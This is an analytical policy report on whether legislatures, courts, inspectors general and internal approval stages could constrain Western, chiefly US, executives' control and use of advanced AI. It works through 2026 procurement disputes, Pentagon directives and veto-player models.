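# Whether democratic checks and balances would constrain executive control of advanced AI in Western governments

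## The question and how to test a check

In a constitutional democracy, the executive carries out the laws, commands the armed forces and runs the intelligence services. It includes the president or prime minister, the ministers, and the agencies and armed forces they direct. A check is any person or body other than the leader that can stop, reverse or punish an executive decision. For example, a legislature can refuse money, a court can void an order, an official can decline to sign, and voters can vote the leader out.

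Western executives are gaining access to advanced AI, meaning general-purpose AI that can do much of the work of skilled officials, analysts, officers or engineers, alone or in large teams. A system that drafts logistics plans could also sift the messages of every critic of the government, or help a defeated leader stay in office. Whether anyone would stop a president or prime minister from using it that way is partly an old constitutional question, but AI could also let a government act with far fewer people. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that this could undermine checks designed for "a world which runs on human labour".

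### What it means to control an AI system

Governments usually gain control of advanced AI by buying access to it. A company trains and keeps the model, and an agency pays to use it on terms set by contract. The US Department of Defense does this through GenAI.mil, a platform meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. The platform opened with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026 for sensitive but unclassified work.

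A supplier under contract can refuse government demands, but it may be penalized for doing so. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, insisted on terms against mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply-chain risk", which a federal judge ruled illegal in August 2026. The model can also decline individual requests, and the Pentagon has tried to reduce those refusals too. It asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on records that The Intercept sued to obtain.

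A government can also leave a company in private hands and tell it what to do. In the United States the most likely instrument is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president compel firms to accept national defence contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the Act also gives the president authority over the distribution of materials, services and facilities. If the government used it to claim most of the computing power, nobody outside its own project could train a leading model. The result would look much like nationalisation, even though the owners would keep their shares. She says it is contested whether the government could do this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

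The US government already directs AI companies in softer ways. Under a June 2026 executive order, it asks them to let national security agencies examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, and according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), it gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, nonetheless treats it as de facto licensing. A company that hopes to sell to the government may find it hard to refuse such a request.

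Ownership would give the state the most control. It would hold the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), command the staff and decide what to train next. The moves reported from Washington in 2026 stop well short of this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested a five percent government stake in the leading AI companies (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake...*). A stake that size would bring income and some influence, but hardly command. In October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) noted that he had not said what powers it would have.

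Hastings-Woodhouse considers a single AI project under direct government control. She recommends a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject decisions such as training a new model. This makes sense because a state that owns the model has no supplier who might refuse, so every remaining check has to come from the constitution, statute or the people inside the project.

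### Separated powers, before and after the decision

Montesquieu argued in 1748 that liberty depends on having different people make laws, carry them out and judge cases under them. Forty years later, while defending the proposed US Constitution, James Madison explained what would motivate officials to keep these powers separate. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. Legislators would resist a president who tried to take their power because they would want to keep it for themselves.

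How well that works depends on how the leader is chosen. In a presidential system like the American one, voters elect the president and the legislature separately, and each serves a fixed term. The president's opponents may control Congress, and its members do not owe the president their seats. But Congress cannot dismiss a president for bad policy. It can remove one only if a majority of the House of Representatives votes to impeach and two-thirds of the Senate then votes to convict.

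In a parliamentary system such as Britain's or Germany's, the head of government depends on a majority in parliament, which can withdraw its support. On paper, this makes removal far easier than in a presidential system. But the majority usually consists of the leader's own party or coalition, whose members would be bringing down their own government. France combines the two systems, with a directly elected president and a prime minister who answers to the National Assembly. So the claim that the legislature can stop the executive means different things in Washington and in London, and judging a particular government requires knowing which kind of legislature it has.

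A check's timing matters as much as its structure. Some checks act before a decision by withholding something the executive needs, such as a confirmation vote, an appropriation, a judge's warrant or a required signature. Others act afterwards, through a lawsuit, an audit, a parliamentary inquiry, impeachment or an election. Delay holds the executive back when the law requires prior consent, but helps it when it may act first (which political scientists call unilateral action), because everyone else then has to organise to undo what it has done.

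A check that acts afterwards also depends on the harm being reversible and on the body that would reverse it still existing with its powers intact. People tend to take both conditions for granted. Courts can order a ministry to delete an unlawful database, but they can do less about copies, or about an opposition that the database has already helped to break up. Speed makes this worse, and 80,000 Hours suggests that very fast AI progress might leave elections too slow to have much influence.

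Requiring prior approval delays action in a real emergency. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might run a national programme, says that traditional checks "weren't designed for this" and asks for robust oversight, but it also insists on speed because of competition with China.

### Is a government project safer than private control?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put great faith in the constitutional checks. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that AI systems much smarter than humans ("superintelligence") would arrive by about 2030 and would be the most powerful military weapon, at least at first. Democracies decided long ago that elected governments should command such weapons. A company's chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government,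 and would not need employees' help because AI would have replaced most of them by then.

He contrasted that prospect with the state's institutions, which include constitutions, courts, laws, norms and generals who refuse illegal orders. He wrote that these "have withstood the test of hundreds of years", whereas the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed at the first test. (He presumably had in mind November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who was back within days.) He also drew a comparison with nuclear weapons, arguing that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, yet nobody thinks the remedy is private nuclear arsenals. He added that only a government could protect the model weights from Chinese espionage, and that hard choices about safety in a crisis required a proper chain of command.

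Aschenbrenner called his main claim descriptive. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, and thought a joint venture built on defence contracts was more likely than outright nationalisation. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes this forecast, arguing that armies also depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computing, and governments mostly remain customers for these. In 2026 the Pentagon is still largely a customer for AI too.

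The argument about safety, which is separate from the forecast, relies on the long record of constitutional government. That record comes from states that had to persuade people to act for them. Generals can refuse an illegal order because the government needs them to carry it out. If AI did the work of officers and clerks, the record would be weaker evidence, for the same reason that Aschenbrenner fears a chief executive without employees. The nuclear comparison is also less apt here, since a president cannot use nuclear weapons to run a tax office or read intercepted mail. Aschenbrenner did want Congress involved and suggested Senate confirmation for the project's key officials, but he left open how the checks would work from day to day, remarking that hardly anyone had tried to figure it out.

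He also weighed the state mainly against the lone chief executive. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, made a different comparison in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they updated in March 2025. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across all cognitive work. They asked whether the West should develop it in one centralised project or in several, given that the US government will be closely involved either way. Their best guess was that one project would probably do harm on balance, because it would concentrate power. They describe three mechanisms:

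- **The loss of rivals.** The single project gathers more resources. At the same time there are fewer outsiders with the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice, and no competitor to outdo on safety.
- **Narrower access.** Competing companies have a strong reason to sell better AI sooner, to more people, for less money. A monopoly lacks that reason, so everyone outside it ends up weaker relative to it.
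- **Closer ties to government.** There is only one president, and official attention is finite. With fewer projects, each becomes more entangled with the state, gains its non-AI resources and loses independence from it.

They argue that together these would raise the risk of an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI in place of human supporters to seize power illegitimately.

They grant that a single project could have safeguards. Many companies might fine-tune its models and compete to sell access. Rules might force it to publish its capabilities, or forbid it to buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. But they object that all of this would be a matter of policy. A firm with rivals has to sell its products widely or go under, whereas a monopoly would do so because of a rule that the people in charge can change. Madison had a similar worry about constitutions,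 and called limits that exist only on paper "parchment barriers".

Hadshar and Davidson weigh this against the benefits of a single project. Western developers would race each other less, and so be less tempted to skimp on safety. They discount this benefit somewhat, since regulation could also slow a race and competition sometimes pushes companies to be safer. Pooling Western computing power might lengthen the American lead over China and leave time to slow down later, or it might provoke China into speeding up. The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection, but it would be a more tempting target.

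They say repeatedly that their verdict is tentative. It would change if someone designed checks that worked for a single project, or if it turned out that only a centralised project could keep the weights safe. It also depends on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 percent. A reader who thinks the chance is much higher may reasonably care more about slowing the race and less about who holds the power.

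Policy and competition are not fully separate safeguards, because a government can use policy to end competition, through a forced merger or an order under the Defense Production Act. Nor does competition between suppliers necessarily restrain the government as a customer. When Anthropic held out for its terms, the Pentagon had other leading models to put on its platform. Having several AI projects leaves more experts outside the government who could recognise an abuse, but it also gives the executive more sellers to choose from.

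The argument has since spread well beyond AI researchers. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues against leaving such a weapon to oligarchs, while Adam Thierer takes the opposite side in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But Hadshar and Davidson themselves think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects, and a good version needs checks that work.

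### Four tests

A check works against a particular decision only if all of the following hold.

1. It learns of the decision in time to act.
2. It has the legal power to stop the decision.
3. It has reason to use that power, which usually means that using it will not cost the people concerned their careers, their party or their safety.
4. The executive obeys, and so do the people and machines that carry out its orders.

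This report uses the tests to organise the evidence. They don't match any standard scale in political science, but they separate failures that need different remedies. For example, more transparency would not help a court whose rulings the government ignores.

The check on President Truman's seizure of the steel industry in 1952 passed all four tests. Facing a strike during the Korean War, Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills and announced it in a national broadcast, so the seizure was public from the start. The owners sued at once. The Supreme Court had the power to declare the order unlawful. Its justices held office for life and had little to fear from the president. Although Truman or Franklin Roosevelt had appointed all of them, they ruled against the seizure by six to three. Truman gave the mills back the same day.

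The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a case where only the first test failed. Congress controlled the money, and wartime committees were already looking for waste in military contracts. The project could not have run for long if Congress had refused to fund it. But almost no member knew what it was, and the handful of congressional leaders who were briefed in 1944 heard about it when the factories were already going up. Aschenbrenner cites keeping Congress in the dark as a mistake to avoid repeating. The same weakness can appear in peacetime. By mid-October 2026 the White House had still not published its framework for reviewing AI models, and Conner lists who has access to it among the open questions.

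A check must pass all four tests to work, so moderate doubts about each add up quickly. For illustration, if a legislature has an 80 percent chance of passing each test, given that it has passed the ones before, its chance of stopping the decision is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. If three such checks failed independently, the chance that at least one would stop the decision is about 79 percent. Real checks seldom fail independently, so three may be little more effective than one. Classifying a programme can hide it from a committee, a judge and the voters, and one disciplined party can hold both the presidency and the legislature.

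## Who holds the AI, and which approvals a use must pass

The first people who could stop a misuse of AI work inside the executive. A system normally has to pass several approval stages before a US agency starts using it. Officials must agree to the contract, the security arrangements, the testing, the legal basis and the deployment itself. After that, someone still has to authorise each particular act, such as opening an investigation or firing a weapon, but that person may be as junior as a clerk or a lieutenant.

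How well each approval stage constrains a president or a cabinet secretary depends on who can waive it, who can dismiss the reviewer, and whether it rests on a statute or on an order that the executive can withdraw on its own.

### From purchase to use

Consider a language model that reads records about people and ranks them for investigation. A tax agency might use it to choose which returns to audit, and a military intelligence office might use it to choose whom to watch. Either way, it would pass through roughly these stages:

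| Stage | Who consents | Who can waive it or replace the reviewer | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A contracting officer | The agency head, who sets policy on terms | Procurement statutes, but mostly executive policy for AI terms |
| Security authorisation | A senior official who accepts the security risk | The agency head, who appoints that official | Statute for the duty, executive guidance for the steps |
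| Testing | Programme staff, and for major weapons a Senate-confirmed test director | A civilian agency's chief AI officer can waive it; the president can dismiss the test director | A budget office memo for civilian agencies; directives and some statutes for defence |
| Legal review | The agency's general counsel or the Justice Department | The president, who can dismiss either one's leaders | Mostly executive rules and custom |
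| Deployment | Agency managers, or senior defence officials for some autonomous weapons | The chief AI officer or the deputy secretary of defense | A memo or a directive |
| A particular act | The official or commander in charge, and a judge where the law requires a warrant | A superior can replace the official but not the judge | The Constitution and statutes for searches, executive rules for much else |

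The contract comes first and determines what the company may refuse. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has tried to leave companies very little they can refuse. On 9 January 2026 he told his department to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

President Trump went further on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He ordered national security agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that service members depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law allows, agency heads must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions for up to a year, but must report each exception to two White House advisers. An agency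 therefore needs an exception to keep such a company as a supplier, but not to drop it. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often forbid the supplier to retain any data. A company under such a contract may have a contractual right to object to a use but no way to discover it.

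The system next needs security authorisation. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 makes agency heads responsible for protecting their systems, and in practice a senior official signs an authorisation to operate. That official checks whether outsiders could break in or secrets could leak, so they would have little reason to reject a model that accurately ranked the government's critics if it ran on a well-defended server.

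Testing has the same limit, since it mainly establishes whether the system works. It can still expose a model that invents evidence or singles out one group, if there are enough testers to notice. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent operational test office by about half. The law Congress passed to create that office did not protect its headcount.

Finally, a use must pass legal review, which is the main check under an "any lawful use" contract. The agency's general counsel normally decides whether the use is lawful. Hard questions may go to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the rest of the executive treats as binding. The president appoints and can dismiss both the general counsel and the head of that office. The military also has its own lawyers, and in February 2025 Hegseth replaced the most senior ones in the Army and the Air Force.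 In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) ask what reforms might prevent biased legal opinions from clearing harmful uses of AI.

Approving a system is also different from approving each use of it. A lawyer may clear the ranking model for finding foreign spies, and an official may later type in a different question. Unless someone reviews individual queries, the second use does not go through the earlier approval stages.

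### Civilian agencies: the budget office rules

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the main AI rules for civilian agencies. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, requires special precautions for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its likely impact and monitor it afterwards. They must also train the staff who use it, keep a human accountable and offer people a way to appeal. OMB gave agencies a year to comply or stop using the system.

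According to OMB figures cited in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventories. They classed 445 of them, about one in eight, as high-impact. Agencies classify their own uses, so a tax agency that used the ranking model might say that the score was only one input among many and therefore not a principal basis for the audit.

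An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the precautions by recording in writing that they would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency head chooses this officer, so a determined agency head could appoint someone willing to grant waivers. Lower-ranking staff may have less protection from dismissal than they once did. Caputo cites a February 2026 rule that lets the government move some career officials into at-will posts, which lack the usual dismissal procedures and appeals. Trump put the rule into effect by executive order in June.

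A 2020 law requires OMB to issue guidance on AI but leaves most of the content to the executive. M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memorandum, and a later budget director could replace it too. M-25-21 acts as a check mostly by informing people. Journalists and congressional staff can learn from the published inventory which AI uses exist, and people who can appeal a decision have a reason to ask how it was made.

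### The Defense Department: Directive 3000.09

The civilian memorandum does not cover national security systems. The best-known military rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), first issued in 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not ban any type of weapon, although many people believe it does.

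The Pentagon requires two senior reviews of an autonomous weapon. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development. Before anyone fields it, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman must all approve it. At the first review, the officials look for, among other things, a design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a plan for realistic testing, and a preliminary legal review. At the second, they need a completed legal review and evidence that the weapon, the training, and the controls work. If the algorithms or the intended targets change substantially, the weapon must go through both reviews again.

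These questions are demanding about safety but less so about abuse, because reviewers largely ask whether the weapon does what its commander intends. The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. If a commander meant to target protesters, a weapon that did so reliably would meet that part of the standard. The legal review must cover domestic and international law, but it examines the weapon and its intended use rather than an order that someone gives later.

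Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the department had not made clear what an "appropriate" level of human judgment is or who decides. In a 2018 paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the government defended "appropriate" as a flexible term, since the right level can differ between weapons and situations. That flexibility may be sensible engineering policy, but it leaves a reviewer who wants to refuse approval with little to cite.

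Many systems never reach the senior review. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks, and semi-autonomous weapons that engage only targets a person has selected. It does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover the ranking model, even if the model's output determines whom a drone crew looks for. Forethought points out that no specific regulation covers general-purpose military AI, although such systems might eventually run large cyberattacks or command whole battalions.

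The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need" if any reviewing official requests it. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate sections on testing and legal review. But the secretary could rewrite or rescind the whole directive, since no statute requires the reviews.

The law gives Congress a right to be informed, but the reporting duties do not require anyone in Congress to agree. According to the Congressional Research Service, the secretary must tell the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of any waiver. These duties help with the first test of a check, learning of the decision in time, though a notice may still arrive after someone has used the weapon.

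By 2019, seven years after the senior review began, no weapon was known to have gone through it, according to Lawfare. Secrecy may be part of the reason. Without known cases, it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the reviewers would stop bad weapons or approve them.

### What changed in June 2026

Trump's June memorandum rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 directive on AI in national security, and its associated guidance. A companion framework to the Biden memorandum had prohibited some uses, including tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, and had required risk assessments for high-impact uses. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said the old memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

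The new memorandum also prohibits agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". EPIC, a privacy group, dismissed its assurances about civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum does keep commanders and agency heads accountable for obeying the law. But a ban on unlawful surveillance depends on what the executive's lawyers call lawful, so it gives an analyst something less definite to cite than a list of forbidden uses does. Outsiders also cannot sue to enforce the memorandum, because it creates no legal rights against the government.

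Trump also ordered two sets of replacement rules within 90 days, by 3 September: a new version of Directive 3000.09 and a policy for AI in national security systems, which was to follow the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". The directive's revision was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described a continuing dispute over what counts as an autonomous weapon. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so any assessment of a particular weapon depends first on whether the 2023 text still applies. Some of the current rules may be secret, because the June memorandum also called for a classified annex.

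Hegseth has been shortening approvals for particular weapons by memo. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November document meant to reform the lengthy process of buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Slow approvals are dangerous when hostile drones are overhead, but a secretary who can speed up a review by memo can probably also weaken it that way.

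Unlike these rules, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, sets up voluntary early government access to frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the order covers, using classified tests of their ability to attack computer systems. Developers may then share a covered model with the government before other "trusted partners" receive it. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that companies can decline to share a model early but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessments.

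The order adds no approval stage for the government's own use of the models. It provides for limits on use but leaves them to a framework that officials would write with the companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that leading developers agreed to that framework at the White House on 4 August, and that the administration did not plan to publish it. Her account, based on reports and an unnamed source, suggests that the government would hold the models in secure environments, log access in detail and restrict even the company's own staff. The logs could help an investigator, but only one with the clearance and authority to demand them.

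A more open channel already existed in May, when all five leading US developers were giving a centre in the Commerce Department access to their models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership, argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", Nolan reported.

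### Inspectors general

Inspectors general are the executive's internal auditors. They can demand records, interview staff and report wrongdoing to Congress, but they cannot veto a contract or a deployment. Since 2022, the law has required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons before removing one.

On 24 January 2025, four days after taking office, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including the Defense Department's, without the notice or reasons required by statute. Eight sued. In September, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors, partly because the president could send the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

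The inspector general offices kept working, although the White House withheld money from their coordinating council in October 2025 before releasing part of it, and Trump chose a former Republican congressman as the Labor Department's inspector general. In December, the Pentagon's acting inspector general reported that Hegseth had broken department rules by using the messaging app Signal on his personal phone to send sensitive information about an attack. Hegseth called the report an exoneration. The report is decent evidence that career investigators will still criticise a sitting secretary, but the press had already exposed the episode, and the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for the inquiry.

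A secret AI programme would be harder to oversee. By law, the defense secretary can block the department's inspector general from pursuing audits that involve sensitive operations or intelligence, if the secretary judges this necessary for national security. Congress must then be told, but again it has no veto. O'Keefe and colleagues question whether inspectors have the technical skill to audit AI. They also doubt that inspectors' independence will be easy to preserve as the Supreme Court moves towards the unitary executive theory, the view that the president must be able to control and dismiss everyone who exercises executive power. The Court took a large step in that direction in June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

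### When the reviewers share a boss

Suppose that five reviewers must approve a use of AI, and each has a 30 percent chance of stopping a particular abuse. If they decide independently, the probability that the abuse gets past all of them is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. If all five follow the same superior, they in effect make one decision, and the abuse gets through 70 percent of the time. Adding a sixth reviewer would lower the probability to about 12 percent if all six decide independently, but would leave it at 70 percent if they all follow the same superior.

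Most departments probably fall somewhere between full independence and full conformity. If the five reviewers judged for themselves half the time and conformed the other half, about 43 percent of abuses would get through. Waivers matter just as much. If the superior could waive the whole review and did so half the time, about 58 percent of abuses would get through even with five fully independent reviewers.

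The numbers are only illustrative, and the 70 percent is generous in that it allows for the superior objecting. If the superior wants the abuse, reviewers who simply obey will stop none of it.

The senior review of autonomous weapons involves four officials across its two rounds. Three answer to the defense secretary, the fourth is a serving officer, and the president can dismiss them all. Their professions and staffs differ, so an engineer may notice something that a policy official would miss. This gives them some independence in finding honest mistakes, but much less when the secretary knows exactly what the system will do and wants it anyway.

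### What a later government inherits

Andrew Peterson, of the University of Poitiers, argues that approval procedures can be dangerous because they outlast the people who wrote them. To use AI in official decisions, a government must turn broad laws into stable criteria, thresholds and records that reviewers can check. A later government with worse intentions can study those criteria and learn what reviewers will approve.

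Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, sets this out as a formal model. He divides everything an executive might do into clearly permissible actions, clearly impermissible ones and a contested set in the middle. A review procedure gives each action a pass or a flag, and he calls the resulting boundary the "alignment surface". The game has three stages:

1. Lawmakers and institutions set the slow-moving safeguards.
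2. Agencies, under pressure to modernise, choose how widely to use AI and how far to standardise the review.
3. A successor takes over, who is an autocrat with probability δ, and weighs the gains from eroding democracy against the risk that others will detect, contest or reverse it.

The model has a threshold above which an autocratic successor can gain by exploiting the system it inherits. Better oversight can push a government over that threshold. Clear rules and good records first deter blatant violations, but after that, further standardisation mostly helps an insider find abuses that pass review. Later democratic governments may also struggle to get back below the threshold because their daily work depends on the system.

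Peterson gives the example of an executive who wants to turn a regulatory agency against political opponents. With human staff, the executive must persuade many officers to read the rules selectively and give consistent excuses, and any of them might leak. With an AI-based review, officials can revise a submission until it passes, then do the same across thousands of cases. Peterson acknowledges that people can learn any standard procedure this way, but he thinks AI makes the problem worse because the same kind of review can spread across so many different tasks.

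This theoretical result shows that the problem can arise under certain assumptions, but doesn't estimate how often it does. Peterson also partly accepts a strong reply, that the records that make a system predictable also make abuse traceable. Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning and create records that other AI systems can search for suspicious behaviour. Caputo would require a dossier on each AI system that an agency uses in its decisions, covering its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. Under this proposal, courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly.

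Both sides can be right about the same log, because an official who gets a case past the reviewer model on the fortieth try has learned what will pass but has also generated 39 rejections. Those rejections are evidence of probing if the agency keeps every attempt and someone outside it can read them. If the agency keeps only the approved version, the
 decision looks clean. This fits Peterson's model, in which limits on access and repeated attempts are safeguards in their own right.

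So deciding who receives the records matters more than deciding how much to record. Forethought proposes that the government log its use of AI comprehensively, treat the logs as federal records and send automatic warnings of suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee. A president could order all of this now, but a successor could cancel it, so making it last would take an act of Congress.

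## What the US Congress can block

A president can cancel most of the executive's own rules on AI, so a lasting limit has to come from Congress. Congress is slow to pass anything, which restrains a president who needs a new law and protects one who can act without it.

### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis gave the standard account of why laws are hard to change, most fully in his 2002 book *Veto Players*. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a law can change. For a US statute, the veto players are the House, the Senate and the president, though two-thirds of each chamber can override the president's veto. Tsebelis calls the alternatives that every veto player prefers to the existing policy, or status quo, the winset. If there are none, the policy stays as it is.

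The winset, the set of policies that could replace the status quo, tends to shrink as veto players become more numerous or further apart in their views. But a new veto player whose views lie between those of the existing ones blocks only changes that they would have blocked anyway, which Tsebelis calls absorption. When one disciplined party holds the presidency and both chambers, the three formal veto players in the United States may effectively act as one.

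Having many veto players weakens a president who needs a new law but strengthens one who can act first, as Terry Moe and William Howell showed in *The Presidential Power of Unilateral Action* (1999). An executive order or a contract takes effect without a vote and becomes the new status quo. Congress then has to pass a law to undo it, which the president can veto, and every veto point that would have slowed the president's bill slows the repeal instead.

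Moe and Howell also doubted that legislators would defend Congress as an institution, as Madison had hoped. A president gains personally from a stronger presidency, but each of the 535 members gains very little from a stronger Congress and has constituents to look after.

In 2025, Trump wanted Congress to override state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to strip a version of this measure from his tax bill, and in December negotiators left it out of the annual defence act, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. Days later, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did less than a statute would have, because a president cannot cancel state laws by decree, but opponents in Congress would have needed a new law to stop the order.

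### A worked example

Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how freely the executive may use advanced AI. At 0, the executive needs express permission from Congress for every use, and at 10 it may do as it likes.

| Who or what | Position |
|---|---|
| Existing policy | 3 |
| House median, the member with half the House on each side | 4 |
| Senate median | 5 |
| Override pivot, whose vote completes a two-thirds majority | 7 |
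| President | 9 |

Everyone prefers policies closer to their own position, and a member who is indifferent goes along with the president. If the president asks for a statute:

1. The House median is one point from existing policy, so this member accepts anything up to one point on the other side, which is 5.
2. The Senate median is two points from existing policy and accepts anything up to 7.
3. Both chambers must agree, so only policies between 3 and 5 can pass.
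4. The president wants as much freedom as possible and gets 5.

Now suppose the president acts by order instead:

1. The order moves policy to a point the president chooses. Congress can pass a bill to bring it down, but the president will veto the bill.
2. The override pivot then decides. If the order set policy at 7, the pivot already has exactly what this member wants and will not vote for any change.
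3. If the order went to 9, the pivot would be two points away and would support any bill down to 5. Both chambers would happily pass 5. An order at 8 would let them pull policy back to 6.
4. The president therefore does best by stopping at 7.

An executive order gets the president two points more than a statute would, even though most members of both chambers would like to bring the policy down. But a president who overreaches can end up with less.

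The example assumes that a single scale captures the whole dispute, that everyone knows everyone else's position, and that members vote on policy rather than party loyalty. It also assumes that Congress learns of the order, that no court voids it, and that it needs no new money. Each assumption affects the result. If the order is secret, for example, the president can go straight to 9. The Senate's filibuster, which lets 41 senators block most bills, could make a statute even harder to pass. If the 60th senator needed is at 3.5, the president can get at most 4 by statute.

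Doing nothing has the opposite effect when a new use of AI needs funding from Congress each year. If Congress doesn't fund it, the use stops and policy returns to 3. This puts the median House member back in control, and that member will fund nothing beyond 5.

### The Congress elected in November 2026

The midterm elections gave the opposition Democrats about 255 House seats and at least 54 Senate seats from January 2027. The table shows what they can do alone if every member votes and none defects.

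| Action | Votes needed | Votes needed from the president's party |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a spending bill in the House | 218 | None |
| Reject a nominee in the Senate | 51 | None |
| Impeach | 218 | None |
| End a filibuster | 60 | 6 |
| Convict after impeachment | 67 | 13 |
| Override a veto | 290 and 67 | 35 and 13 |

The election moved the medians a long way but the override pivot much less. In the House, the pivot is now roughly the 35th most willing of 180 Republicans to override a veto. Suppose the medians fall to 1 and 2 on the scale. They would refuse to raise existing policy above 3, so the president could gain nothing more by statute. But if an earlier order had already moved policy to 7 and the pivot was still at 7, the order would survive the landslide. A small shift in the pivot would matter more than the large shift in the medians. If the pivot moved to 6, that member would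 support a repeal bill that brought policy down to 5.

The record suggests that party loyalty makes presidential vetoes hard to override. In 2019 Trump declared a national emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had declined to fund in full. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, with 59 senators in favour, and Trump vetoed the resolution. The House vote to override him was 248 to 181, which was 38 votes short, and only 14 Republicans supported it. In January 2026 the House tried to override his veto of a Colorado water pipeline bill. The same bill had passed both chambers without a recorded objection, but supporting it now meant opposing the president, and the override failed with 248 votes in favour and 177 against.

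Congress overrode only one of Trump's first-term vetoes, that of a defence authorisation act, in the weeks after he lost the 2020 election. The House voted 322 to 87 and the Senate 81 to 13. A limit on AI is much more likely to survive a veto as part of a bill that members badly want, under a president whose influence is fading, than as a bill of its own.

### Money

The Constitution forbids spending without an appropriation made by law, so a House majority could in principle end an AI programme by declining to fund it. But the money comes in huge bills that also pay soldiers and air traffic controllers. The median House member therefore has to compare the president's AI policy with a government shutdown, and may well accept more than 5 to avoid one.

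The executive can also get around Congress's refusal to provide money. During the October 2025 government shutdown, the administration paid the troops with about $8 billion left over from earlier research funds. The Pentagon's research money normally remains available for two years and its procurement money for three, so an AI project can still have funding after the majority that approved it has lost control of Congress.

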